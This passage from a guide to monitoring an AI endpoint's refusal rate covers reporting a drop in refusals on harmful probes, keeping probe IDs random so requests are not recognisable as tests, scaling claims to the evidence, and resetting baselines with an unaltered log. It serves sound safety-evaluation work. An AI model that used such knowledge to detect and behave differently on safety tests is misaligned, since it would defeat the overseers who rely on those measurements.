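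- the number of probes, and the refusals and total answers before and after the change
- the likely range of dates, with times and time zone
- the results of the five checks, including any that were inconclusive
- a description of the judge and a sample of complete answers from both periods
- the request IDs

OpenAI returns an ID with every response and recommends that customers log it. Customers can also attach their own ID, which is useful when a request times out before the response arrives. The monitor should make these IDs random and keep the record of which ID belongs to which probe private, because an ID such as "safety-probe-117" would identify the request as a test. For the same reason, the monitor should share the full list of probes only in confidence, if at all, and withhold the reserve set.

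The claim should go no further than the checks support:

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The measured refusal rate changed | The series, with a test that allows for the search over dates |
| The endpoint's behaviour changed | Also checks of the code and judge, and repeated probes |
| The change affected this model but not the control | Also a steady control endpoint |
| The model became less safe on these topics | Also the harmless partners, different probes and a reading of the answers |
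| The provider updated the model | Confirmation from the provider, or a changelog entry that describes the update |

In the invented series, the monitor could write that refusals on its 200 harmful probes fell from 90.1% to 85.9% around day 16. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 2.4 to 6.0 points. These figures may slightly exaggerate the change because the monitor chose the date from the same data. The report should also give the result from the 1,200 repeated answers.

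### Setting a new baseline

After a confirmed fall in refusals, the old centre line is no longer useful for finding the next change. If the line stays at 180 refusals while the model averages 172, nearly every daily count is below it, and the long-run rule signals continuously.

The monitor should keep the original line on the chart as the reference for safety and add a working line, drawn only from the date of the change, to detect further shifts. In the example, the 11 days after the change have a median of 172, which could serve as a provisional working line. The monitor should wait at least 20 days after the alarm before freezing this line, and leave out the days that set off the alarm because they tend to make the new level look lower than it is.

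Each regular summary should then give two differences, one from the working line and one from the original. If the rate later falls from 86% to 84%, the summary would show a new fall of 2 points and a total fall of 6. If the provider corrects the fault and the rate returns to 90%, the monitor can go back to the original line without collecting another baseline.

The monitor should never overwrite old scores, probes or lines. A dated log can record each new line with its value, the days used to calculate it, the evidence for the change and who approved it. If the provider later explains what happened, the monitor adds the explanation as a new entry and leaves the original entry unchanged.
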